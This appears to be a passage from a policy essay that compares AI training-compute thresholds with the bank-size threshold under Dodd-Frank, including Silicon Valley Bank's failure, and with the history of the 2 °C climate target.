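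Some banks also arranged their business around the $50 billion threshold. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets slightly below it for several years. A bank that stops growing at that point may be no less safe, but JOLT Digest warns that a developer that stops training at a compute threshold could release a more error-prone model than it otherwise would have. It adds that thresholds may push developers towards designs that need less compute, whether or not they are safer.

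In May 2018, nearly eight years after Dodd-Frank, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets. Banks with less than $100 billion left the category immediately, and the Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter requirements to banks between the two figures. Its 2019 rules sorted the larger banks by several measures, including foreign business and reliance on short-term funding.

Silicon Valley Bank showed the weakness of the new arrangement. It roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and at the end of 2022 it had $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, and it had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. It failed on 10 March 2023. Two days later the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors.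 Officials thus treated the bank as a danger to the whole financial system, even though it was below the law's main threshold. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed both the looser rules and slow supervision. People still disagree about whether the old rules would have saved the bank.

Bank assets are easier to verify than training compute. Banks report their assets every quarter and auditors check the accounts, while a developer need not publish its operation count. A bank can also sell assets and drop below the threshold, but a model's training total can only grow. The speed of change differs even more. Congress took almost eight years to raise the bank threshold fivefold, while the compute used to train leading language models has been growing fivefold every year.

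### The 2 °C target

The 2 °C limit in climate policy began as a rough guess. In the mid-1970s the economist William Nordhaus observed that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He used this as a provisional limit and called his method of choosing it unsatisfactory.

Later advisers reached the same figure somewhat more carefully. In 1995 a scientific council advising the German government took the highest global average temperature of the last interglacial period, about 16.1 °C, and added a margin of half a degree. The result, 16.6 °C, was about 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. The size of the margin was a judgement, and a margin of a full degree would have produced a different target.

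The EU's environment ministers adopted the 2°C figure in 1996, and the G8 countries recognised it in July 2009. It then entered the Copenhagen Accord that December, the Cancún Agreements in 2010 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. By then nearly every government supported it, and it had much more research behind it than in 1975. Like 10^26, it spread before anyone had shown that it was the right place for a line, but it also led thousands of scientists to study what would happen on either side, which 10^26 has not done.

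That research and pressure from small island states made the target stricter. The Paris Agreement kept the 2 °C figure, aiming to hold warming "well below" it, and added the aim of pursuing efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reported that 1.5 °C of warming would destroy 70% to 90% of warm-water coral reefs and that 2 °C would destroy more than 99%.

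A global average does not show how much faster the Arctic warms, how far the sea will rise in later centuries, or how acidic the oceans become. It also doesn't determine which country should cut its emissions or by how much, and the Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own pledge. No single country or company can cross 2 °C and take on duties by doing so.

A compute threshold has nearly the opposite strengths. It identifies which developers have duties, but not which outcome the law is meant to prevent. Temperature is much closer to the harm than an operation count is, although the harm itself comes from floods, heat and failed crops. The climate equivalent of training compute is cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, which are also a running sum of an input.

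Climate scientists can convert emissions into warming with reasonable confidence. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. A tonne from an efficient power station warms the planet as much as a tonne from an old one, so the conversion does not go out of date when technology improves. By contrast, the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, and nobody has a figure for how much harm that ability would add.
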